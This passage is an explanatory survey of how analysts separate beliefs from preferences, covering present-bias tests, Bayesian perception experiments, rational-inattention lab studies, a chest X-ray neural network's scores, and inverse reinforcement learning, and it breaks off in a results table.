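The table's first row matches the assumption behind the usual regression in this literature, but its β is neither a lower nor an upper limit, since other rows give values on both sides of it. Strack and Taubinsky also reconsider an experiment on the timing of work that Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger published in 2015. If the burden can change at both dates, the data are compatible with any β from 0.66 to 1.12, even after removing the most extreme 20 per cent of the individual estimates. Adding the participants' decisions about whether to commit to a plan does not determine β.

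If an analyst assumes that nothing relevant changes between the two dates, every revision must reflect present focus, and the same people should revise by the same amount each time. But in a field experiment on food choice by Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger, people's tendency to switch towards unhealthy food on one occasion had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency on another, so stable differences between people explain 4 to 11 per cent of the variation. In the 2015 experiment on work, they explain at most 2 per cent. Changing circumstances are therefore a serious rival explanation for much of the data.

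### Priors and costs in perception

Experiments on perception have the same ambiguity, with the loss from an error in place of utility. Suppose someone hears a tone and has to say whether it was long or short. If long tones are four times as common as short ones and both errors are equally bad, she should say "long" unless what she heard favours "short" by more than four to one. She should follow the same rule if the tones are equally common but missing a long one is four times as bad as missing a short one. An experimenter who sees only her answers cannot tell whether she thinks long tones are more common or thinks missing one is worse.

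*Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers* (Sohn and Jazayeri, 2021) turned this ambiguity into a test. In colour vision, metamers are lights that look the same but differ physically. Prior–cost metamers are different pairs of a prior and a cost function that have the same best policy. The experimenters switched people from one pair to another and checked whether their behaviour changed. Someone who had found the best policy by trial and error would have no reason to alter it, but someone who tracked the prior and the costs separately would have to relearn them, and her answers could drift away from the best policy while she did.

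The results supported the Bayesian account when people judged time intervals, but not when they had to correct for a rotation between their movements and what they saw, although researchers had explained both tasks in Bayesian terms. *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference* argues that in most experiments of this kind, simpler algorithms with no direct access to priors or costs could also produce Bayes-optimal behaviour.

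Modellers usually fix either the beliefs or the preferences to estimate the other. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) note in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* that Bayesian models very often assume bell-shaped priors and costs that grow with the square of the error, although several earlier studies suggested other cost functions. If the assumed cost is wrong, the analyst may mistake an effect of the true cost for an effect of the prior.

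Adding tasks can reduce the number of assumptions needed. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* describes an experiment in which people located sounds and lights separately as well as together. The researchers used the separate tasks to narrow down the priors and the noise in each sense before they modelled how people combine sight and hearing. This helps as long as people use the same priors in both kinds of task.

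### Asking for beliefs

The economist Charles Manski thinks choices alone are a poor basis for studying decisions under uncertainty. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), he illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people value fairness.

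Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three care only about their own money, and three maximise the product of the two players' payoffs, which is a strong form of fairness. The three types in each group hold different beliefs about how the responder will react. With £12 to share, they make the following offers.

| The proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Cares only about own money | Values fairness |
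|---|---|---|
| Rises from ½ for an offer of nothing to 1 for an even split | £3 | £6 |
| Rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an even split | £6 | £6 |
| Rises steadily from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of everything | £6 | £8 |

Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are selfish. An even split is therefore weak evidence that the proposer values fairness, unless the analyst knows what the proposer expected. Manski gives another example, from education, in which young people ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings from schooling. A researcher who assumes otherwise may wrongly conclude that they do not care about earnings.

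Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, which Manski finds implausible in many settings. For example, a student trying to predict the return to a degree faces the same problems of inference as labour economists, who have studied the question for decades and still disagree. Manski recommends asking people for their probabilities, which survey researchers in economics have increasingly done since the early 1990s. An analyst who knows what the proposer believes can work out which preferences would lead to the offer.

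This remedy assumes that people have probabilities in mind and report them honestly. For vaguer beliefs, Manski suggests that researchers ask for a range of probabilities. Honesty is harder to secure, because paying people for accuracy distorts the answers of anyone with a stake in the event, such as the wife in the scoring rule example.

Tsakas avoids the distortion by asking about something else. Suppose the husband is in a trial of a new drug and has a 50 per cent chance of receiving it instead of a placebo. His wife does not know which he gets. The analyst pays her for accurate answers to two questions: how likely is it that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he does not? Once she knows whether he is well, she has no reason to care which treatment he received, so the payment does not distort her answers. Say she answers 0.8 and 0.4. If w is her overall probability of recovery,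 then

0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.5

so w is 0.25. She therefore gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to his taking the placebo and recovering. Since the chance of the placebo is 0.5, she thinks that without the drug he would recover with probability 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

The method replaces the assumption that she is indifferent to her husband's health with several weaker ones. She must not care about the drug once she knows the outcome, she must accept the 50 per cent figure, and she must think a placebo leaves his chances unchanged. She must also believe the drug makes some difference, since otherwise both answers would be 0.5 and any w would fit. If one of these assumptions is doubtful, the analyst can look for another proxy, such as a gene that has a known frequency and is correlated with recovery.

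### Stable prices and varied information

Strack and Taubinsky's remedy is to price the options in something whose value to the agent does not change between the two dates. Suppose someone would pay $1 in advance to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, with probability 0.2 she would pay $5 to have the healthy snack instead, and with probability 0.8 she would pay $1 to have the unhealthy one instead. Her average price for the healthy snack over the unhealthy one is then 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20. A time-consistent agent's advance price would equal the average of her later prices. Here it is $0.80 higher, so the analyst can reject time consistency, which he could not do from the choices alone.

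Prices can also be used to estimate β. In a 2019 study, Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin asked people how much work they would do for various amounts of money, paid later. If people ask for an average of $10 to do a task when they decide in advance, and $12.50 when they have to do it straight away, β is 10/12.5, or 0.8. The calculation assumes that money is worth the same to them however tired or hungry they are, which is plausible for small sums that arrive much later, but less plausible for large sums paid to someone whose income is uncertain. Something other than money can also be used, such as work due in a year, if nothing that happens in the next week is likely to change how burdensome that work looks.

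Even with prices, the analyst cannot be sure that a gap comes from present focus, because Strack and Taubinsky's test assumes that the agent knows how likely each state is. Someone who wrongly expected to feel overfull half the time would also pay too much for the healthy snack in advance.

An analyst can also separate beliefs from preferences if he knows or can vary the agent's information. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) shows that the analyst can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities by observing how often an agent makes each choice under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. If the analyst knows how the signals arise, one source is enough. The walker example gives a rough idea of why. Her radio forecasts rain on 70 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. If she takes her umbrella exactly when it forecasts rain, and does so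 on 35 per cent of mornings, her prior p for rain must satisfy 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.35, so p is 0.3, however much she minds getting wet.

This calculation treats the observed frequency of forecasts as the frequency she expects, so it fails if she is wrong about the weather. It also needs observations from many mornings. Lu's method suits repeated decisions such as hiring, lending and medical advice, but, as Tsakas points out, it cannot reveal what the wife believes about a single illness.

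Duraj's example also involves repeated decisions. An employer hires applicants from one group more often than equally able applicants from another. The employer may underestimate the second group or may value its success less. An analyst cannot tell which from hiring rates alone, but Duraj shows that it is possible if the analyst also sees how the hires perform and how the employer chooses from a wide range of options.

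### Settling for a range

An analyst who cannot identify a belief or preference exactly may still be able to narrow it down. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers a new prosecutor who knows that a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. She wants to infer the judge's prior, the share of defendants he thinks are guilty before hearing any evidence. At one extreme, each convicted defendant was guilty with probability one half and everyone acquitted was innocent, so the prior is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. At the other, everyone convicted was guilty and so were half of those acquitted, so the prior is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 per cent. Any prior in between also fits, so the range of possible beliefs is wide even though she knows the judge's utility function exactly.

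The range can be narrower when the analyst sees states as well as actions. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) use such data in *Revealed Bayesian Learning* to infer an unknown utility. Two states are equally likely, and an agent can bet on either. A correct bet is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. In the first problem she can only bet. She bets on each state equally often and is right 80 per cent of the time. The second problem adds a safe option with an unknown utility m.

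| Her choice in the second problem | How often she makes it | State 1 is true | State 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 1 | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Bet on state 2 | 25% | 20% | 80% |
| Safe option | 50% | 40% | 60% |

When she takes the safe option, a bet on state 2 would have won 60 per cent of the time, so m is at least 0.6. When she bets on state 2, she wins 80 per cent of the time, so m is at most 0.8. The analyst can narrow this range by assuming that she chooses freely from a fixed set of information structures, all at the same cost. In the second problem she could then have used her information from the first, ignored the safe option and earned 0.8. She actually earned 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.5m, so m is at least 0.7.

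If she had the same information in both problems, m must be 0.8. She bets on state 2 half the time in the first problem and a quarter of the time in the second, with the same accuracy. Caplin and colleagues show that she must therefore sometimes have taken the safe option at the same posterior where she at other times bet on state 2. So she was indifferent between the safe option and the bet at that posterior, which fixes m exactly.

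De Oliveira and Lamba obtain a range for preferences without assuming anything about what agents learned, apart from independence between them. Suppose the analyst does not know the discount factor d of the firms that can bet on a technology now or wait. If a share g of them wait and then bet on X, rearranging the earlier limit of 3 − 2/d gives

d ≥ max{4/5, 2/(3 − g)}

The second term is larger only when g is above 0.5. It requires d to be at least 0.83 when g = 0.6 and at least 0.91 when g = 0.8.

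The analyst can sometimes raise the lower limit on d by looking only at the firms that wait. Suppose half of all firms bet at once, 45 per cent wait and bet on X, and 5 per cent wait and bet on Y. Then g is 0.45, and the formula gives a lower limit of 0.8. The deviation rule used to derive the limit doesn't change immediate bets, so the same argument applies to the waiting firms by themselves. Nine in ten of them bet on X, so d must be at least about 0.95, as in the earlier example. The analyst cannot conclude from such data that firms are impatient, because even a very patient firm will bet at once if it expects no news.

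The bound of 4/5 holds even if the firms care more about payoffs in one state than in the other, because it comes from a comparison within each state. The term 2/(3 − g) does depend on the relative importance of the states. If every payoff counted double when Y succeeds, at least 85 per cent of firms with a discount factor of 0.9 could rationally wait and then bet on X, compared with 78 per cent under the original payoffs. An analyst who saw 85 per cent do so could not tell whether the firms were more patient than he had thought or had more at stake if Y succeeded.

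## What happens when the tests are run on people and machines?

In a laboratory, the analyst can set the odds of each state, choose the payoffs and record whether each answer was right. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed students at New York University and Columbia a screen of 100 balls, some red and some blue. The students chose between options whose payoffs depended on the number of red balls. They knew the odds of each possible number and had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have been right almost every time. Very few did so. Dean and Neligh therefore attribute the mistakes to unwillingness to spend effort rather than a limit on what the students could see.

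Each student faced the same problem at least 50 times, with the balls rearranged each time, so the researchers could estimate how often that student chose each option in each state. They then paid each student for one randomly chosen question, plus $10 for turning up. In some experiments they paid in "probability points", each giving a 1 per cent chance of winning a cash prize.

### Do people look harder when more is at stake?

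In the experiment on rewards, 52 students said whether a screen showed 49 or 51 red balls, which were equally likely. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. There were 200 questions but only one payment, so a correct answer was worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest.

In this task, the "no improving action switches" condition requires a student to answer "49" at least as often when there are 49 red balls as when there are 51. The condition for costly attention, "no improving attention cycles", requires that accuracy never falls as the reward rises. The pooled data satisfied both conditions, with accuracy rising from 67 per cent at 5 points to 75 per cent at 95. When each student's data were analysed separately, 81 per cent of students showed no significant violation of either condition, 17 per cent violated only the attention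 condition, and 2 per cent violated only the action condition.

These percentages depend on how the researchers handled sampling error. A student whose true accuracy never falls as the reward rises may still score worse at a high reward by chance. Dean and Neligh therefore counted a violation by an individual only if chance was an unlikely explanation. When they tested the condition on actions in the pooled data, they instead presumed a violation and required strong evidence against it.

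The individual test is lenient. With 50 answers at each reward and accuracy around 70 per cent, accuracy would have to fall by about 18 percentage points between two rewards for a simple comparison to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Someone who guesses without looking at the screen will usually pass too, and should, because guessing is rational for a person whose cost of attention is high enough. When Dean and Neligh fitted several models to each student's answers, a model in which the student gathered no information fitted best for 29 per cent of students. A pass therefore shows only that some cost of attention could explain the student's choices.

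A failure also doesn't prove that a student chose badly. The condition on attention assumes that looking takes the same effort throughout the session, but students were more accurate in their first block of questions than in later ones, which suggests that they got tired or bored. When Dean and Neligh dropped the first block, the share of students without a significant violation rose to 88 per cent. Some of that rise may only reflect having less data, which makes violations harder to detect.

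Another experiment, with 28 students, tested whether attention responds to incentives at all. Option A paid 50 points whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. In one version, option B paid 40 points with 49 red balls and 55 with 51, so learning the number was worth at most 2.5 points on average. Adding option C, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, raised this value to 27.5 points.

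If people's attention were fixed, adding C could only draw choices away from A and B. But across all versions, when 51 balls were red, students chose B 56 per cent of the time with C available and 28 per cent without it. Apparently C led them to look more carefully, and they then found that B was the best option. The increase was significant for 39 per cent of the students individually. This result counts against theories in which mistakes come only from shifting tastes or from a fixed amount of noise in perception. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, had already reported that people adjust their attention to incentives in simple tasks.

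### Do people use the odds they are given?

Dean and Neligh also varied the prior. They offered 54 students $10 for correctly saying whether there were 47 or 53 red balls, and told them the probability of one of these numbers, which was 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85. A student who ignores this probability will choose the less likely number too often.

Most students did not make this mistake. None significantly violated no improving action switches at even odds, while 2 per cent did at 0.6 and 0.75, and 11 per cent did at 0.85. At 0.85, students chose the likely number 91 per cent of the time when it was correct and 51 per cent of the time when it was not. In 1,000 such questions, they would choose the unlikely number about 150 times and be right about half the time. This is just accurate enough to justify those choices, so the pooled data at 0.85 neither clearly pass nor clearly fail.

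The 11 per cent may have combined the odds with the evidence incorrectly, or they may have followed Bayes' rule with a wrong prior because they had not taken in the stated odds or did not believe them. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that their test of optimal choice also assumed that students accepted the odds, and they suggest measuring students' priors in future experiments.

### A cost function that predicts too much

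A general theory of costly attention says only that accuracy should not fall as rewards rise. Economists often assume something more specific, that the cost of information is proportional to the expected reduction in Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For the task with 49 or 51 red balls, this implies

p / (1 − p) = exp(r / κ)

where p is the probability of a correct answer, r is the reward and κ is the cost of a unit of information. One observation is enough to determine κ and predict everything else. If the pooled students were a single person, an accuracy of 67 per cent at 5 points would imply 99.7 per cent at 40 points and near-certainty at 95. The actual figures were 71 and 75 per cent.

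Pooling exaggerates the failure, because a group of people with different costs responds more gradually than any one of them. But the pattern also appears in individuals. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons between two rewards for the same student. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the model predicts in 66 of them, and significantly faster in 8.

The entropy model also implies that all states with the same payoffs are equally easy to recognise. In an experiment, 23 students judged whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold near 50, and they made more mistakes when the number was close to the threshold. These results reject the entropy model's cost function, but they don't show that the students chose irrationally, since other cost functions fit the same data much better.

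### Is the capacity for attention fixed?

Some theories assume that people can choose how to direct their attention but cannot increase the total. Under this assumption, anything a person managed to learn for a large reward was also available to her for a small one. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, turn this into a condition. If α_i is the information she used in problem i, and J(α, u) is again the expected utility from the best use of information α, then her choices must be optimal given her information and satisfy

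J(α_i, u_i) ≥ J(α_j, u_i) for every pair of problems i and j

The costly-attention condition adds up differences like this one around a cycle, so a gain in one problem can offset a loss in another. The fixed-capacity condition rules out each such gain separately, so if only the reward for a correct answer changes, accuracy must be the same at every reward.

The results for the 52 students who judged red balls don't fit a model in which attention has a fixed capacity. On 5-point questions they earned an average of 3.34 points per question, but they would have earned 3.77 with the attention they gave to 95-point questions. A model in which attention takes effort can explain why they passed up the extra 0.43 points, because the same improvement was worth about 8 points when the reward was 95.

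Caplin and colleagues applied the condition to five tasks from existing experiments, all of which paid participants in probability points. Two tasks came from Dean and Neligh, two from Dewan and Neligh (2020), and one from a 2020 online experiment by Andrew Caplin, Dániel Csaba, John Leahy and Oded Nov. The accuracy figures below compare the lowest and highest rewards or, for the dots and angles tasks, the lowest and highest quarters of a range from 1 to 100 points.

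| Task | Subjects | Cash prize | Accuracy, low to high reward | Fixed capacity rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there 49 or 51 red balls? | 52 | $40 | 67% to 75% | Yes |
| Are three or four of seven equations correct? | 55 | Similar | 83% to 84% | No |
| Are there more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes? | 814 | $10 | 63% to 68% | Yes |
| How many dots are there, from 38 to 42? | 81 | $10 or $20 | 48% to 71% | Yes |
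| Which of five angles is this? | 81 | $10 or $20 | 45% to 44% | No |

The researchers used a Wald test to check whether sampling error could explain the observed differences in accuracy. If true accuracy were constant, differences as large as those for the balls, shapes and dots would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. For the equations and angles, chance could reasonably explain the differences.

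The equation task is weak evidence for a fixed capacity, because subjects were already right 83 per cent of the time at the lower reward and there were only two rewards to compare. The angle task is stronger evidence, because the same 81 people did much better at counting dots when the reward was higher. A person can count dots again to check an answer, but staring longer at an angle may not help. Capacity may be fixed for some tasks but not others.

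In the shapes task, the raw frequencies violate the costly-attention condition as well. Accuracy was 69 per cent at 16 points and 68 per cent at 32. An analyst who ignored sampling error would therefore have rejected both theories. But each person answered only three questions at 16 points and two at 32, and a gap of one percentage point could easily arise by chance.

### Do the payoffs reveal the subjects' utility?

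An experimenter knows how much money she offers but not how much a subject values it. A choice that looks like a mistake when the analyst treats money as utility may be ordinary risk aversion, as with the safe £4 in the earlier betting example.

Lottery tickets are meant to solve this problem. Suppose a subject thinks Red has a 0.6 chance of winning. A safe option gives her 50 tickets, a bet gives her 100 tickets if Red wins, and each ticket adds 1 percentage point to her chance of a $20 prize. The safe option gives her a 50 per cent chance of the prize, and the bet gives her a 60 per cent chance. Only two outcomes are possible, $20 or nothing, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers $20 should bet, however risk averse she is. The analyst can set the utility of the prize at 100 and of nothing at 0, so that each option's expected utility equals its expected number of tickets.

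The method assumes that subjects treat a chance of receiving tickets like any other chance of the prize, which is part of the theory being tested. Dean and Neligh saw a possible exception in the experiment with options A, B and C. When all three were available, students chose the sure 50 points slightly more often in the state where C paid 100 than in the state where it paid nothing, so they would have gained a little by choosing C whenever they chose A. The difference was only 2 percentage points and not significant, but Dean and Neligh suggest that some students may have liked the certainty of 50 points, even though the points only gave them a chance of the prize, in which case points don't measure utility exactly.

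Subjects also have to trust the lottery. In the online experiment with shapes, they made the random draw themselves by stopping a clock on their own computer and using its last two digits.

Many of the tests do not need such precise utilities. When each question has only two possible payoffs, the condition on actions requires only that subjects prefer the larger one, which is why Dean and Neligh could pay cash when they varied the odds. The attention conditions for the tasks in the table also require only that subjects prefer more points to fewer, so a risk-averse subject paid in cash would face the same accuracy requirements. The exact utilities matter for the entropy model and for choices like the one between A, B and C.

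Payments also leave out things that subjects care about, such as the satisfaction of being right. If that satisfaction is worth k points whatever the reward, the entropy model would predict that accuracy rises more slowly with the reward. But to fit the pooled accuracies of 67 and 75 per cent, k would have to be about 150 points, more than the 100 that guarantee the $40 prize, so satisfaction alone is an implausible explanation for the slow rise.

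### A neural network as a decision maker

Machines seem to avoid the problem of unknown utility, because engineers choose the loss function that a machine is trained to minimise. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) tested CheXNeXt, a neural network that looks for disease in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 X-rays, of which about 1.3 per cent were labelled "pneumonia". The state is whether an X-ray has this label, and the network's action is a score between 0 and 1.

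The researchers varied the loss function instead of payment. For a score a, the loss is −β log a if the label is pneumonia and −(1 − β) log(1 − a) if it is not. A higher β increases the loss for a missed case. They trained the network 400 times at each β value (0.7, 0.9 and 0.99) and averaged its scores for each X-ray to reduce the effect of randomness in training.

If the network's information puts the probability of pneumonia at γ, the score that minimises expected loss is

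βγ / [βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ)]

When β is 0.5, this equals γ. When β is 0.99, an X-ray with a 1.3 per cent chance of pneumonia should get a score of about 0.57. A doctor who read that score as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk, but it is the right score for that loss function. The researchers grouped the X-rays by score and compared each group's average score with its actual rate of pneumonia. The results were close to the formula for every β, so the network appeared to satisfy no improving action switches, meaning that its scores made good use of whatever it had learned.

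The network failed the fixed-capacity condition. The researchers took the scores from training with β = 0.7, used the formula to convert them to suit β = 0.99, and got an average loss of 0.01365. Training with β = 0.99 from the start gave 0.01370. The difference is less than 0.5 per cent, but it was systematic, since training with a lower β gave a lower loss under all three loss functions. To check for sampling error, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples from the network's predictions and corrected for making several comparisons. They rejected a fixed capacity with a p-value of 0.001.

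The scores are barely consistent with costly learning. Swapping what the network learned at β = 0.7 and β = 0.9 raises the loss in one case by barely more than it lowers it in the other, and the condition held in only 53 per cent of the new samples. Caplin and colleagues point out that the scores could have failed the test, because any other assignment of what the network learned to the three loss functions would have violated the condition. Even so, the result gives little reason to be confident that costly learning describes the network.

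The costs in this explanation are "pseudo-costs", which need not correspond to computing time or electricity. They summarise whatever led training to produce one way of reading X-rays when a better one was possible. Computer scientists have suggested that training behaves as if the loss function contained an extra term that penalises complicated solutions. An analyst who knows the loss function therefore may not know everything that influences the result of training, just as an analyst who knows the payments does not know everything a student cares about.

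Engineers often train a medical classifier with a loss function that reflects the doctor's priorities, for example by giving cases of pneumonia 99 times the weight of other cases. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared this method with training without weights and converting the scores afterwards. In their X-ray experiment, the unweighted method gave a lower weighted loss at every stage of training and in all five runs. They found a similar advantage when a different kind of network classified ordinary images.

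Their explanation is that the weights give the right incentive for choosing a score but weaken the incentive to learn. With a weight of 99 to 1, the best score is about 0.92 for an X-ray with a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for one with a 50 per cent chance. The network therefore gains little in training from learning to tell such X-rays apart. An analyst who saw the weighted network make avoidable errors might conclude that it had the wrong objective, even though it had the one its designers wanted.

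### Language models and lotteries

Language models are harder to test this way. Researchers can ask a model to choose between lotteries, but its training loss does not specify how much it should value the prizes. They can also offer it points in a prompt, but it may not choose as if it valued them.

One approach is to leave the utility function unspecified and test whether any single function fits all the choices, as economists do with shoppers. Caplin and colleagues cite two studies, by Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023) and Jeongbin Kim and colleagues (2024), that test whether language models satisfy axioms of choice between lotteries. Developers have replaced the models of those years several times, so neither study is a good guide to how current models choose. If a model passes such a test, some utility function fits its choices there, but the same function may not predict its choices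 elsewhere. If it fails, no utility function in the class the researchers allowed fits its choices.

Researchers can also compare a model's choices with the probabilities it states. Suppose a model says that Red has a 0.8 chance of winning, but takes a safe 6 points over a bet that returns 10 points if Red wins. The bet would yield 8 points on average at that probability, so the choice does not fit it if utility is proportional to points. The model may not be using the stated probability to choose, its choices may reflect risk aversion, or it may not choose by expected utility at all. Offering lottery tickets for a single prize instead of points would rule out risk aversion only if the model's choices favoured a higher chance of the prize.

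## Can goals be inferred when the agent's rationality is also in doubt?

The researchers who tested students and neural networks chose the payoffs themselves. An analyst who watches people in daily life often knows neither what they want nor how well they pursue it.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that aims to infer what an agent wants from what it does. It represents those wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Most methods assume that the agent acts to get a high total reward over time.

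Some engineers use IRL to make a robot copy an expert. The inferred reward need not be the expert's own, as long as the robot performs well. Others hope to find out what people want so that machines can help them get it, which requires the right reward function. Most methods assume that people choose optimally, apart from random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a job will take.

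### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an analyst can infer if he does not know the agent's planner, the procedure that turns its reward function into behaviour. They assume that he already knows its policy, meaning what it would do in every state, so further observation cannot help him. He is looking for a planner p and a reward function R that produce the policy π:

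p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann's "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018) proves that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces π from that reward function. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Suppose a walker sees either rain or a grey sky when she sets out. She takes her umbrella if it is raining, but if the sky is only grey she leaves it at home and often gets wet. The natural explanation is that she wants to stay dry but is careless when it isn't raining yet. The table compares this explanation with four others that fit her behaviour equally well.

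| Planner | Rain: take | Rain: leave | Grey: take | Grey: leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless: best action in rain, worst under a grey sky | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Careless, reversed: worst action in rain, best under a grey sky | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

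Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. With the indifferent planner, the walker wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. With the greedy planner, she wants to do exactly what she does, so her reward function only copies her policy, like the utility functions over histories discussed earlier. With the anti-greedy planner, she always does what she dislikes most.

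In the last row, she wants to get wet, so she succeeds under a grey sky and makes a mistake in the rain. A machine that tried to help her based on this explanation would hide her umbrella.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. They show that the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible:

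1. Take the shortest program for any pair of planner and reward function that fits. Adding a brief instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for the policy.
2. A few more lines turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, they are "give 1 to the action the policy picks and 0 to the others" and "take the action with the highest reward".
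3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.

Reversing the walker's goal is just as simple, since it adds only two minus signs. The reversed planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the reversed planner and the reversed reward function together produce the same policy as the original pair. Reversing a second time restores the original pair, so the true pair is not always the shorter of the two.

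Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the degenerate ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify how far people fall short of their goals in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and an explanation has to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their own minds, so the policy alone does not seem to determine which choices are irrational.

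The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If wants and biases actually produce the behaviour, a reasonable explanation can be very long and still be part of the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be longer than the reasonable one, but only by a few lines, and the reversed goal would still be about as simple as the true one.

One could object that the argument proves too much, since physicists rely on simplicity even though they could replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. But a physicist who can predict every event, including the results of experiments nobody has run, has most of what he wants. The analyst can already predict everything the walker will do, but still does not know her goal, and so does not know whether to hand her the umbrella or hide it.

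The result also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the reasonable explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to languages that can express operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum in a short program. Ordinary languages meet this condition, but no theorem establishes that they are the right ones for measuring simplicity.

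Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy pair, which must run the policy once for every possible action, but the indifferent planner runs it only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

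### How costly could a wrong goal be?

Suppose a machine acts on a person's behalf without knowing her reward function R. Its regret is the difference between the best expected total it could have achieved for her and what its policy π achieves:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

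Suppose the machine has to decide whether to pack the walker's umbrella. Either packing it is worth 1 to her and leaving it out is worth −1, or the other way round. If the machine packs it and she wanted it left out, its regret is 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, it achieves 0 on average where it could have achieved 1, so its regret is 1 in either case, and no other policy guarantees less.

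This worst case does not show that a large regret is likely. If a machine assigns a probability of one in a million to her wanting to get wet, it can pack the umbrella with almost no expected regret. But it cannot have learned that probability from her behaviour, which fits both goals.

### What counts as a mistake?

People judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

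Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Nobody concludes that he wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. But someone who explained his behaviour by a strong preference for immediate rewards might conclude that he enjoys writing at night. A machine that made this inference could delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

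A few assumptions can rule out many of the possible explanations. If the analyst assumes that the walker cares only about whether she gets wet, he can discard the three degenerate explanations. Suppose she meets rain on 80 mornings in 100 and a grey sky on the other 20. If he also assumes that she chooses correctly more often than not, he can conclude that she wants to stay dry. Both assumptions are plausible here, but the second would mislead him about someone who is trying to give up smoking and fails on most days.

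Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win his money and think, from the cards, that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that she is probably behind.

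If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could read the code to see how it estimates the chance of winning. One version would calculate the chance from the cards and call if it is above one half. The other would calculate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. This works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a brain has no labelled variables. Asking Alice might help, but her answer is also behaviour, and the analyst has to assume that she is honest and understands her own mind.

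### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

An analyst who knows what people want in some tasks can study their mistakes there and use what he learns to infer their goals in other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that moved around small grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square. Each type also had a noisy version.

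The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. They then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks, and measured how much true reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward.

| How the researchers obtained the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the agent was optimal | 67.0% |
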